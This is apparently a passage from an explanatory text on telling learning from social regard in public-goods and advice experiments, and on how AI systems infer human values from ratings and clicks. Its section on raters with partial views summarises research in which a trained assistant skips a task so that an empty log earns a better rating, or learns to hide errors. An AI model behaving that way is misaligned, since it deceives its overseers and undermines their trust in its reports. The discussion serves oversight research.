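Experimenters can also replace the peer with a computer, which people are unlikely to care about pleasing. Economists have done this in games where people contribute money to a group, and Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring did it in a study of advice, *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018).

In the first experiment, 20 students in Freiburg saw 91 dots flash one after another and marked where the first had appeared. Each then saw a partner's mark for the same dot. On some trials the student could move her own mark towards the partner's, and on others she watched the partner decide whether to move. The students believed their partners were people in other rooms, but an algorithm produced all the partners' marks. One partner moved 55 percent of the way towards the student's mark on average, and another moved only 30 percent, although the two partners' initial marks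 were equally accurate.

The students moved further towards the partner who had listened to them more. They also liked that partner better, rating them 7.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.94 for the other. But they did not rate the two partners' accuracy differently, so they do not seem to have thought the partner who listened more was better at the task.

A learner has no reason to reward a partner for listening to her. She might even rely more on a partner who ignores her, because that partner may have good reason to doubt her eyesight. In later sessions, students rated their own performance lower after working with a partner who ignored them, but rated the partner about the same. These beliefs should have made them rely more on the partner who ignored them.

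To test whether the effect depended on the partner being human, Mahmoodi and colleagues told 30 more students that they were working with one person throughout, and another 30 that they were working with a computer. Both groups were actually paired with the same algorithm, which either began or stopped listening partway through. Students who thought their partner was human moved about 5 to 8 percentage points further towards the partner's mark when the partner was listening. Students who thought it was a computer did not, and most of them moved further when it was not listening, as someone learning from the partner might.

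This is good evidence that regard produced the difference, but it doesn't show which kind of regard. Mahmoodi and colleagues suggest that people may value returning a favour, want to punish a partner who ignores them, or fear losing their influence. Some may refuse to give way because they don't want to look inferior. Telling people that the partner is a computer weakens all these motives at once and also removes the audience.

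The label can also change beliefs. Overall, students moved 42 percent of the way towards the computer's marks but only 34 percent of the way towards the human partner's. If we assume they did not care about agreeing with the computer and thought both partners equally reliable, k is 0.42. For the human partner, 0.66 = 0.58/(1 + λ), so λ is about −0.12. This would mean that, on balance, the students preferred not to agree with another person.

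Perhaps they did, but they may instead have trusted the computer more, although they did not rate it as more accurate. Foroughifar's experiment with boxes and balls raises the same difficulty. People there made fewer mistakes when a computer replaced their neighbour, so replacing a person with a computer changes more than social regard.

The comparison between partners who listen and partners who don't is less vulnerable to this problem. If students trust computers more whether or not the computer listens, they will move further towards its marks in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions may not change. The extra trust would explain the missing effect only if it depended on whether the computer listened.

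*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (2021) describes a similar task in which the partner was either a computer or a robot. Neither group relied more on a partner that had followed their judgements, and if anything both relied on it slightly less. People seemed to respond mainly to how competent the machine appeared. A robot is arguably more like a social partner than a program on a screen, but people did not reciprocate with it either.

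## Is cooperation in experiments concern for others or gradual learning?

For more than thirty years, economists have disagreed about why people give money away in a common type of laboratory game. The players may care about one another, or they may misunderstand the rules and need time to learn that giving loses them money. A player who wants only money should give nothing in this game, so any mistake she makes looks like generosity.

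### The public-goods game

In the version that Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used, four players each receive 20 units of money. Each decides privately how much to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them gave. Every unit in the fund therefore pays 1.6/4 = 0.4 units to each player, including the one who gave it. A player who gives c, in a group that gives C altogether, earns

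20 − c + 0.4·C.

If everyone gives 20, each player earns 32, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 20. If one player keeps her money while the other three give all of theirs, she earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. Giving a unit always costs the giver 0.6 and earns the other three a total of 1.2.

A selfish player who understands this gives nothing in a single round. If the players know how many rounds there will be, selfish players give nothing in any of them. Giving in the last round cannot win anyone's future cooperation, so they give nothing then. That removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

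Real players behave differently. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined results from 237 games with 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49 percent of their money in the first round, and the share fell by 2.4 percentage points per round after that.

### Two ways to give less each round

One explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. Conditional cooperators may dislike earning more or less than others, or want to return a kindness. Suppose three of the four players give whatever they expect the others to give on average, and the fourth never gives anything. The three all start by expecting 12 units. After each round, each of them moves her expectation halfway towards what the others really gave:

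new expectation = old expectation + ½ × (others' average − old expectation).

In the first round each cooperator gives 12. She sees two others give 12 and one give nothing, an average of 8, so she expects an average of 10 in the next round and gives 10. The others' average is then about 6.7, and she gives 8.3 in the third round. She is still just as willing to match what others give, but she has learned that they are less generous than she thought.

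The other explanation is payoff-based learning. A player who cares only about her own earnings, but doesn't understand how the game works, tries different contributions and repeats whatever seems to pay. A simple version of the rule is to move another 2 units in the same direction if the last change raised her earnings, and to move 2 units back if it lowered them:

next contribution = last contribution + 2 × (sign of the change in contribution) × (sign of the change in earnings).

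Suppose the other three players always give a total of 30 units. The learner gives 12 in the first round and tries 10 in the second. Her earnings rise, so she gives 8 next.

| Round | Conditional cooperator gives | Payoff-based learner gives | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8 | 27.2 |

Both players learn from experience, but the cooperator learns about people and the learner about payoffs. Only the cooperator has any social regard.

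A learner can also seem to respond to other people's generosity. Suppose she raises her contribution from 10 to 12 just as the others raise their total from 30 to 36. Her earnings go up from 26 to 27.2. She attributes the gain to her own contribution, although it came from theirs, and gives 14 in the next round. An observer sees somebody who gives more when others do. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that most experiments show players both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings after every round, which makes it hard to tell which of the two they are responding to.

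### Removing the reason to be kind

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to measure confusion by making it pointless to give out of kindness. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new partners each time. They could keep each of their 60 tokens for one cent or put it in a fund, which paid half a cent per token to everyone in the group. In the Regular condition, they took home what they earned. In the Rank condition, the player who earned the most in each group received 95 cents, the next received 87, and so on down to 65 cents for the last.

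Giving nothing was still the best strategy in the Rank condition, but the students could no longer all gain by cooperating, because the total prize was fixed. In a third condition, RegRank, the students learned their rank but kept their ordinary earnings, which showed whether knowing their rank changed their behaviour by itself. Each condition had 40 students.

| Condition | Average share of tokens given | Decisions to give something |
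|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44% | 72% |
| RegRank | 23% | 57% |
| Rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributes giving in the Rank condition to confusion, and the additional giving in RegRank compared with Rank to kindness. The additional giving in Regular compared with RegRank could come from either. By this measure, kindness explains about 43 percent of the decisions to give something and confusion about a third. If we count tokens instead of decisions, kindness explains about 23 percent of the giving and confusion 28 percent, and nearly half could come from either.

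Confusion accounted for 81 percent of the decisions to give in the first round and 14 percent in the last, while the share due to kindness rose from 31 percent to 60 percent by the fifth round and then fell. Andreoni suggests that the later part of the decline in giving came from "frustrated attempts at kindness", as many players worked out the game, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others did not join in.

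Besides removing the reason to be kind, paying by rank may have reduced confusion. A student who had not noticed that giving costs money would almost certainly see that it helps her rivals, so some of those who stopped giving may have been confused in the ordinary game. Andreoni's figure for kindness would then be too high. Other errors make it too low. The rank payments made the instructions more complicated, and one student who gave everything to "give others a chance" counts as confused.

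Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had some people play with computers instead of other people. Twenty people played in ordinary groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. In every round, the experimenters told those playing with computers how much the computers were about to give, and that nothing the player did would change it. People playing with humans gave 52.8 percent of their tokens, and people playing with computers gave 28.6 percent. If everything given to computers was due to confusion, then confusion explains 54 percent of what people gave in human groups.

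Between the first round and the last, contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent with computers, but only from 62 to 51 percent with humans. Houser and Kurzban conclude that falling confusion can explain the whole decline. But if the gap between the two conditions measures kindness, then kindness more than doubled, from 16 points to 37. It may have, since Andreoni's players also seemed to become kinder as they understood more. Or people may have learned faster with computers, because the announcements made it easier to see what their own choices did. Some of the 37 points would then be confusion that lasted longer in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban accept that their computer condition may have been less confusing than the ordinary game.

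Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, kept players confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning in this state accounted for 41 percent of the change in contributions over time in the standard game. They treat this as a lower bound, so it is compatible with Houser and Kurzban's result, but it means disappointed cooperators could explain much more of the change than that result suggests.

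### Hiding the other players

In 2013, Burton-Chellew and West had people play the game without knowing that others were also putting money in and sharing the proceeds. Players put money into a "black box" and got some back according to a formula they didn't know. According to Live Science, they contributed about as much as people in the standard game. In another version, which made the benefits to others more obvious, people gave less.

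These players could not have been trying to help people they didn't know about. But similar contributions may have different causes. Someone who knows nothing about a box might put in half her money to see what happens, while someone who knows the rules might give half because it seems fair. So changes in contributions over time are more informative than initial contributions.

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several rules for how players adjust their contributions. The best fit was a learning rule in which players try to increase their own income. Players responded to their groupmates' contributions only when they could not also see their groupmates' earnings. Anyone who understands the game can work out those earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should have made no difference.

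The 2021 analysis tests a more specific prediction. People can learn from their earnings only if the effects of their own choices stand out from the effects of everyone else's. In the earlier example, the learner earned more when she cut her contribution from 12 to 10. If the others had cut their total from 30 to 24 at the same time, her earnings would have fallen from 24.8 to 23.6, and she would have gone back to giving 12. Burton-Chellew and West measure how much of the possible range of a player's earnings is under her own control. With N players and a return of m for each unit given,

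influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

With a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/1.8, or one third, for four players and 12 percent for twelve. Burton-Chellew and West first tested this with a black box. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. When they enlarged the groups to twelve or doubled the return, influence dropped to 11 or 12 percent, and players were still contributing just over half their money at the end. Contributions in the 237 published games also fell faster when influence was higher. Burton-Chellew and West also tested several explanations based on concern for others and concluded that payoff-based learning fits best.

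However, group size and the return also affect an altruist's reasons to give. Doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the cost of giving a unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles what each of the others receives. An altruist might well keep giving for longer at the higher return, no matter how well she understood the game.

In ten other games in the analysis, the return was greater than 1, so giving everything was best for both the giver and the group. Yet players began by giving only about 66 percent, which is harder to explain by kindness. In an article for PsyPost, the researchers say the simplest conclusion from such mistakes is that people aren't much motivated by how their choices affect others. This seems too strong, because a player who can't see what is best for herself probably can't see what is best for the group either. Her mistake is therefore evidence about her understanding, but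 very little evidence about whether she cares.

### Being kind to a computer

Defenders of social preferences answer the problem of changing expectations with the strategy method, in which each player says in advance how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The game then resembles a sequential one in which she moves last. If the others have each given 20, she earns 44 by keeping her money and 32 by matching them, and she can no longer influence what they do. Giving 20 therefore costs her 12 units, whatever she believes about other people. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which 61.3 percent of people were conditional cooperators and 19.2 percent gave nothing.

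The method fixes what a player believes about the others but not about the payoffs, so she may think that giving earns her more when others give. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers. Their behaviour with computers was related to their behaviour with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more.

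One possible reply is that people bring habits of cooperation into the laboratory. Outside it, they rarely join a group in which nobody else can benefit, so they may match a computer's contribution without asking whether doing so makes sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers. If so, an experimenter who subtracts this giving as confusion removes part of the disposition she wants to measure.

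But this reply weakens the case for concern about others' payoffs. If a norm can make someone give when nobody benefits, it may also be why she gives when others do benefit. She might care what the experimenter thinks of her, or simply be doing what people usually do in groups.

### One decision, punishment and a fresh start

A player who decides only once has no earnings to learn from and no disappointing partners to punish. Andreoni notes that the dictator game is also hard to misunderstand, and most of the Dutch participants who played it gave something. Many people therefore give money away knowingly, but we can't infer from this how much of the giving in a public-goods game has the same cause.

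Evidence from one-shot public-goods games is less clear. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 changed average contributions by less than one percentage point. Someone who weighs her own cost against the benefit to others should have given more at the higher return. But a person who didn't understand the return would not respond to it. Neither would a conditional cooperator, because the higher return didn't change what people expected others to give.

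In some versions, players can also pay to reduce one another's earnings. Someone who pays to punish a stranger she will not meet again gains nothing from it, so punishment is hard to explain if players want only money. But it need not come from kindness. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) found that people inclined to give nothing do not leave the punishing to others. They seem to care what others do or receive, perhaps out of anger. The people being punished may just be learning. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) argues this and predicts that people eventually stop responding to disapproval that costs them no money.

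An older result is harder to explain by learning alone. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) restarted the game after ten rounds, and groups that had stayed together immediately returned to their original level of giving. People who had learned that giving loses money should not have forgotten it so quickly, whereas cooperators might well give each other a second chance. Critics answer that a selfish player may also start giving again if she wrongly believes it will pay in a new game.

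### Do players understand the game?

The two sides disagree about what counts as understanding, which limits how far comprehension checks can settle the matter. Wang and colleagues did not let participants start until they had answered every quiz question correctly. Afterwards, they asked how much a player should give to maximise her own benefit if the other members had given 30 units in total. Only 2.5 percent of participants misunderstood in one study and 4 percent in the other. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role.

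Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to another figure from the same work. In the second study, 74 percent of participants gave the wrong answer to a question from the 2016 experiment. The question asked whether the amount a player should give to maximise her earnings depends on what others give. It doesn't, because giving always costs her 0.6 a unit. A participant can work out the amount that earns the most in one case without seeing that it is the same in every case. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have thought their choices could influence others within the same round.

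The second question seems more relevant, because a person who thinks the best contribution depends on what others contribute has a selfish reason to behave like a conditional cooperator. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between answers to it and behavioural type, but with only 72 participants, they could easily have missed one. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues used, even after passing a quiz. In that study, confusion did affect the distribution of types.

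Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with an easier quiz, so we can't tell whether the quiz was what reduced confusion. Participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström prefer a paid six-question test that covers both what is best for the player and what is best for the group. Wang and colleagues maintain their position in their reply, *Confusion should not be used to explain cooperative behavior in public goods game experiments*.

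Longer instructions do not always improve participants' understanding. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), 43 percent of online participants who read short instructions could identify both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group, compared with 32 percent of those who read long instructions with numerical examples.

It may be more useful to tell people which strategies pay most and see whether they contribute differently. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their contributions, on how they responded to others' contributions, or on what they expected others to give. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, but if confusion caused most of the giving, the information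 should have reduced it noticeably.

### Feedback that should make no difference

Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the standard game and changed only what people saw between rounds. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into fixed groups of four for nine rounds. Depending on the group, players saw what their group's members had given, their own earnings, both, or neither.

If players give less because others have let them down, contributions should fall when players can see what others give. If players are learning from their earnings, contributions should fall faster when they can see their earnings. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster when players saw only their earnings than when they saw only others' contributions (95 percent interval 0.6 to 2.7). Over nine rounds, the gap would grow to about 14 points. Seeing others' contributions had little or no effect.

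This is a serious problem for the theory of disappointed cooperators, who should have reacted most when they could see how little others gave. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) had already concluded that falling expectations about others can't alone explain the decline. Some players who saw only their earnings may also have been disappointed, since they could have worked out what the group gave, but this doesn't explain why they cut their contributions faster than players who saw the figure directly.

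The experiment is less conclusive about whether the players cared about each other to begin with. A generous person may know that each unit she contributes costs her 0.6, yet mind the loss more when her low earnings appear on the screen after every round. Showing her the earnings would then make her less generous without correcting any mistake. Still, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* raises a fair question about why researchers who assume that players understand the game from the start show them their earnings each round.

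Newer statistical methods have not resolved the dispute. Hausladen and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They first grouped players whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which a player switches between a cooperative and a selfish intention, each with its own reward function. About 21 percent of players were "Switchers", who often went back and forth between the two intentions. Earlier studies tended to classify such people as "confused" or "other".

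The finding helps predict behaviour, because a Switcher who stops giving will often start again if the others are patient. But a reward function that fits her choices does not show why she switches. She could be annoyed with her partners and then forgive them, or she could be trying different contributions to see which pays. Hausladen and colleagues describe these players as highly exploratory and consider the role of social preferences unresolved.

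### What would count as decisive

Critics of the view that cooperation shows concern for others find it decisive that people behave in much the same way when nobody else can benefit, and change their behaviour when they see earnings they could have calculated. Its defenders rely most on evidence that people who have passed a quiz give more to humans than to computers, and that people still give when told how to maximise their income. These findings can all be true, since people in Houser and Kurzban's experiment gave a good deal to computers and nearly twice as much to humans.

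A further experiment could separate habit from concern for what others receive. After checking that everyone understood the payoffs, an experimenter could add groups in which the other members were real people whose earnings were fixed in advance. A player's contribution would then still affect her own earnings but not theirs. Suppose people gave 10 units in ordinary groups, 6 in groups with fixed earnings and 3 when playing with computers. If the motives simply add up, concern for the others' earnings would explain 4 of the 10 units, and a wish to do as other people do would explain 3. The last 3 could be habit, a wish to please the experimenter, or confusion that remained despite the instructions.

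## What goes wrong when a system learns human values from the wrong explanation?

Suppose the investor's AI assistant has recorded that she named 12 dollars for the share when her research pointed to 10 and her friend said 16. The assistant then finds conclusive evidence that the share will be worth 10 and tells her. If she is a pure learner, she now wants to change her figure to 10, because she has nothing left to learn from her friend's figure. If she is a pure matcher with a regard weight of 0.5, she still wants 12, because she already thought the share would be worth 10.

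If the assistant fills in the figure for her, it can mistake a learner for a matcher or a matcher for a learner. A learner's loss is (a − 10)², which is 0 if the assistant enters 10 and 4 if it enters 12. A matcher's loss is (a − 10)² + 0.5(a − 16)², which is 4 + 8 = 12 if the assistant enters 12 and 0 + 18 = 18 if it enters 10. The wrong figure therefore raises a learner's loss by 4 and a matcher's by 6.

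Both models fitted her earlier choices perfectly, but they now lead to opposite advice. Other models that fitted just as well lead to different answers again. If her informational and regard weights are both 0.2, she wants 11, and if she likes to differ from her friend (λ = −0.25), she wants 8.

The assistant could just tell her the news and let her choose. She would get what she wants in every case, and if she believed the news, her choice would also reveal her regard weight. But people build systems that infer values largely so that they don't have to make every decision themselves.

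### Raters who judge what they think happened

Many developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer, but they can base that choice only on what they believe the system did. The developers fit a reward function to these choices, usually with a logit rule, and then train the system to maximise that reward.

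Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when raters see only part of a system's work, such as a log. They assume that a rater judges a log o by

Σ B(s|o)·G(s),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events s, B(s|o) is the probability she gives to s after reading the log, and G(s) is how good s would be by her own standards. The usual training method leaves out B and treats her as if she had seen everything.

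In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a software package. By default the installer writes to the log only when it fails, so an empty log could mean that it succeeded or that the assistant never tried. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. Suppose the installation works half the time, a success is worth 5 points to the rater, a failure takes away 1, and a detailed log of a success also takes away 1. The table shows the average value of each option and how good it looks to two raters. The trusting rater gives an empty log a 90 percent chance of meaning success, and the sceptical rater gives it 10 percent.

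| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training on the trusting rater's choices teaches the assistant to skip the installation. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system gets better ratings by making raters overestimate it. Training on the sceptical rater's choices teaches it to write detailed logs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the system does something worse to avoid looking bad. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the usual method ranks a worse course of action above the best one, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

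The sceptical rater dislikes long logs, but without one she doubts that the assistant did anything. A developer who ignored her beliefs would conclude that she likes long logs.

Developers who know what raters believe can correct for those beliefs. In four simulated tests, the usual method never found the best behaviour, while a method that used the rater's actual beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the example above, they prove that the corrected method can recover the rater's values, because a run's value must equal the sum of its stages' values, and only one set of values meets that condition and fits the ratings.

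In another example, knowing the rater's beliefs perfectly is not enough to identify the rater's values. The assistant can install a program with error messages on or off, and a successful installation looks the same to the rater either way. We can therefore learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from the ratings. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, we can add 100 points to the value of success with error messages off and subtract 100 from the value of success with them on without changing any rating. A system trained on those values would learn to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's beliefs.

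### Beliefs about features

A rater reading a log of thousands of lines can hardly assign a probability to every course of events that might have produced it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes her beliefs with a short list of features. Her score for an example is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she thinks the feature is present times how much she values it. The paper mentions an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know about this mistake, they can treat the raters' approval as approval of grasping.

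In one of their examples, a rater values valid code at 4 points and subtracts 10 for a security flaw. She reads a valid program, misses its flaw and gives it 4 points. If a system detects the flaw and assumes that she saw it too, it will infer that she doesn't mind flaws. If the system instead takes into account that she missed it, the rating provides no evidence about how she values flaws, so any value would fit, even a positive one that rewards insecure code.

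The developers can fix this by showing her another valid program with a flaw that she does notice. She gives this one 4 − 10 = −6 points, so the system can infer that a flaw lowers a program's value to her by 10. It can then correct her first rating, since the program she liked is really worth −6 to her. More generally, Lang and Forré show that ratings determine the rater's values if her beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover the combinations of features that really occur. Some of those beliefs can be wrong, as long as the developers know what she believes.

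That condition is hard to meet, because developers would need to know which flaws she missed. Lang and Forré suggest deriving a model of raters' beliefs from the internal workings of a large AI model. The derived model would have to be rich enough to express a rater's concepts, but it would not have to match them exactly. They leave this proposal for others to test.

### Beliefs about what comes next

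Developers often show raters short clips of behaviour, and a rater may judge a clip by what she thinks will happen after it ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot looking for treasure. In a simple version, the robot stands on the second square in a row of seven, the treasure is on the seventh, and every step costs 1 point. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One rater knows that the ends of the row are solid walls, while another thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right.

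| Clip | Cost of the clip | Expected further cost (solid walls) | Total (solid walls) | Expected further cost (no walls) | Total (no walls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one step left | −1 | −6 | −7 | −1 | −2 |
| B: two steps right | −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |

The raters have the same goal, but the first prefers B and the second prefers A. A system that counts only what happens in the clips can't explain why anyone would choose B. A system that assumes the second rater knows about the walls will infer that she wants the robot at the left end.

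Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T),

where r is the rater's reward function and V(s_T) is how much further reward she expects after the clip's final state, rightly or wrongly. The system fits r and V separately, so it can put her mistakes about the future into V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under two assumptions, any r that fits all her choices between clips ranks whole futures as she does. One is that a reward function can represent her preferences. The other is that she judges a clip by the future she imagines following it, and thinks its effects on where the robot ends up will eventually fade. The shaped rewards described earlier no longer fit equally well, because they would change her ranking of clips that start in different places.

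In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, the method recovered the same goal from two people who disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the rater then expects the same future after each, so her forecast doesn't affect which clip she prefers.

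The same method could help show whether the investor follows her friend only to stay on warm terms with him. She could compare two months that begin and end on equally warm terms, one in which she followed him and one in which she didn't. She will prefer the month in which she followed him if she enjoys following, but has no reason to prefer either if she only wants warm terms.

These simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, but real raters may not. None of the three approaches allows for raters who want to agree with one another. If a rater can see others' ratings and dislikes standing out, a reward function fitted to her choices will partly describe what the others value.

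### Clicks, interest and popularity

Recommendation systems learn from what people click, buy or rate, and people often choose things that are already popular. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, give the example of a best-selling bicycle. A keen cyclist buys it for its tyres and its speed, while an office worker buys it because it sells well. They model a person's attraction to an item as the sum of two scores:

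attraction = interest + conformity.

Suppose conformity accounts for 1 of the cyclist's 10 points and 8 of the office worker's 10. They are equally likely to buy the bicycle today, but if it goes out of fashion and the conformity scores fall to zero, the cyclist still has 9 points and the office worker has 2. Zheng and colleagues note that infinitely many pairs of scores add up to any one total, so they look for choices in which the two causes have opposite effects.

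If someone clicks on a popular film and not on an obscure one, either interest or conformity could explain the choice. If she picks the obscure film instead, she is probably interested in it, because conformity would have favoured the popular one. The method gives every user and every item one list of numbers for interest and another for conformity. It trains the interest numbers only on choices of less popular items over more popular ones, and the conformity numbers on both kinds of choice. It begins with pairs that differ greatly in popularity, where this inference is most reliable.

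Zheng and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, counting only five-star ratings. They chose test data in which popular films were much less dominant than in most of the training data, to imitate users who are equally likely to come across any film. On the MovieLens data, a standard recommender's top 20 suggestions included 12.9 percent of the films a user had liked in the test data. Adding their method raised this to 16.3 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier correction.

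This is good evidence that the method predicts better when popularity changes, but weaker evidence that its scores measure interest and conformity, since nobody knows the users' true levels of either. A user who did not click on a popular film may never have seen it listed. Someone who likes obscure films because they are obscure would appear to have an unusually strong interest in their content.

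More importantly, "conformity" here includes learning from other people's choices. The office worker may not care what other people ride but think that a bicycle thousands have bought is probably good, as the diners in Beijing may have thought about the most popular dishes. If a review shows that the bicycle has poor brakes, an office worker who was learning from the crowd will lose interest, but one who wants to ride what everyone else rides may still buy it.

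Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, partly address this by dividing popularity into quality and conformity. They assume that an item's quality stays the same over time, whereas its conformity score depends on how many people have clicked on it, with older clicks counting less. The system learns both scores from the data, but when it makes recommendations it sets conformity to zero and keeps quality.

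Zhao and colleagues support the division with two patterns in users' ratings. In most of their datasets, popular items get higher average ratings, which suggests that popularity partly reflects quality. But many items get lower ratings at times when they are especially popular. They take this as a sign that conformity leads people to choose things they don't much like. Ratings could also fall because a fashionable film reaches people who don't usually watch that kind of film, or because viewers learned from the crowd and the crowd was wrong.

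Timing doesn't reliably show whether a person is learning from others or cares about them, because either influence can be brief or lasting. A rush of recent purchases may be good evidence about a new phone, and a person may read a classic because educated people have read it for two hundred years and she wants to be one of them.

Later work has mostly kept the division between interest and conformity. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023) acknowledges that quality and other causes also affect clicks, but models only interest and conformity. *BPL* (2025) measures conformity by how closely a user's opinion matches public opinion, but someone with ordinary tastes would score highly even if she had never heard anyone else's opinion.

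Misreading conformity as interest might also make the problem worse over time. If a system recommends popular items more often, people click on them more often, and the system treats those clicks as further evidence of interest. However, according to *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023), many papers that mention this reinforcement never test for it, for example by following recommendations over time.

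### Asking raters, and varying what they see

The simplest way to find out what a rater believes is to ask her. In the installation example, developers could ask how likely she thinks it is that the assistant installed the package. Her answer need not be exact, since Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But this holds only where knowing her beliefs perfectly would be enough to infer her values. Where errors are hidden, the developers won't know whether she minds, even if she reports her beliefs perfectly.

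The designers would need to change what the rater sees. If she could read the complete record of a few runs, with hidden errors marked, she could rate the two kinds of success separately. Complete records take longer to check, and Lang and colleagues mention research on how best to combine a few of these slower ratings with many quick ones. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, which helps only if its answers are true.

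A recommendation service can more easily vary what people see. It could hide sales figures from a random group of customers and check whether their choices change, which would measure the total effect of popularity. To help separate the reasons for that effect, it could also show some customers a thorough independent test of each bicycle. People who learn from sales figures should then pay less attention to them, while people who want what others have should pay about as much attention as before.

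More variety may also help people discover their own tastes. In the model in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), people learn what they like by consuming things, and they learn slowly if the same goods always come together. Recommending what is already popular keeps people in these combinations. More varied recommendations help both the customer and the observer learn what she likes, though she presumably won't enjoy some of them.

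Researchers can check such methods on simulated people whose beliefs and desires they have set. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), simulated agents travel to places they like but avoid any they believe are closed. If an agent avoids its favourite café because it wrongly believes the café is closed, an observer who ignores beliefs will conclude that the agent dislikes the café. Because the researchers know what the agents like, they can count such mistakes, which they could not do with clicks on a real website.

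### Choosing when several explanations remain

When such evidence is unavailable or impractical to collect, a system can keep every reward function that fits and choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. If the investor's assistant can rule out only negative weights, her λ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and her preferred figure anything from 10 to 12. Her loss from missing that figure by d dollars is (1 + λ)d². Entering about 11.10 minimizes the worst possible loss, which is about 1.2 if she is a pure learner or a pure matcher and less if she is anything in between. By comparison, she would lose 4 if the assistant entered 12 when she wanted 10, and 6 if it entered 10 when she wanted 12.

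The assistant could also weight the explanations by their probabilities. If it considers a pure learner and a pure matcher equally likely, the figure with the lowest expected loss is 11.20. Her past choices fit both explanations equally well, so the probabilities have to come from other evidence, such as how similar people behaved in experiments.

There may be no action that is acceptable under every explanation. Suppose the investor will tolerate a loss of up to 2. She will accept any figure between about 8.59 and 11.41 if she is a learner, and between about 10.85 and 13.15 if she is a matcher. The assistant can safely enter 11 because it is in both ranges. If she tolerates a loss of only 1, a learner accepts nothing above 11 and a matcher nothing below about 11.18, so no figure is acceptable to both.

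A stricter rule would allow the assistant to change her figure only if no explanation implies that the change makes her worse off. The pure matcher already has exactly what she wants, so this rule never permits a change from 12. It protects the matcher but leaves a learner with a figure that she now knows is wrong.

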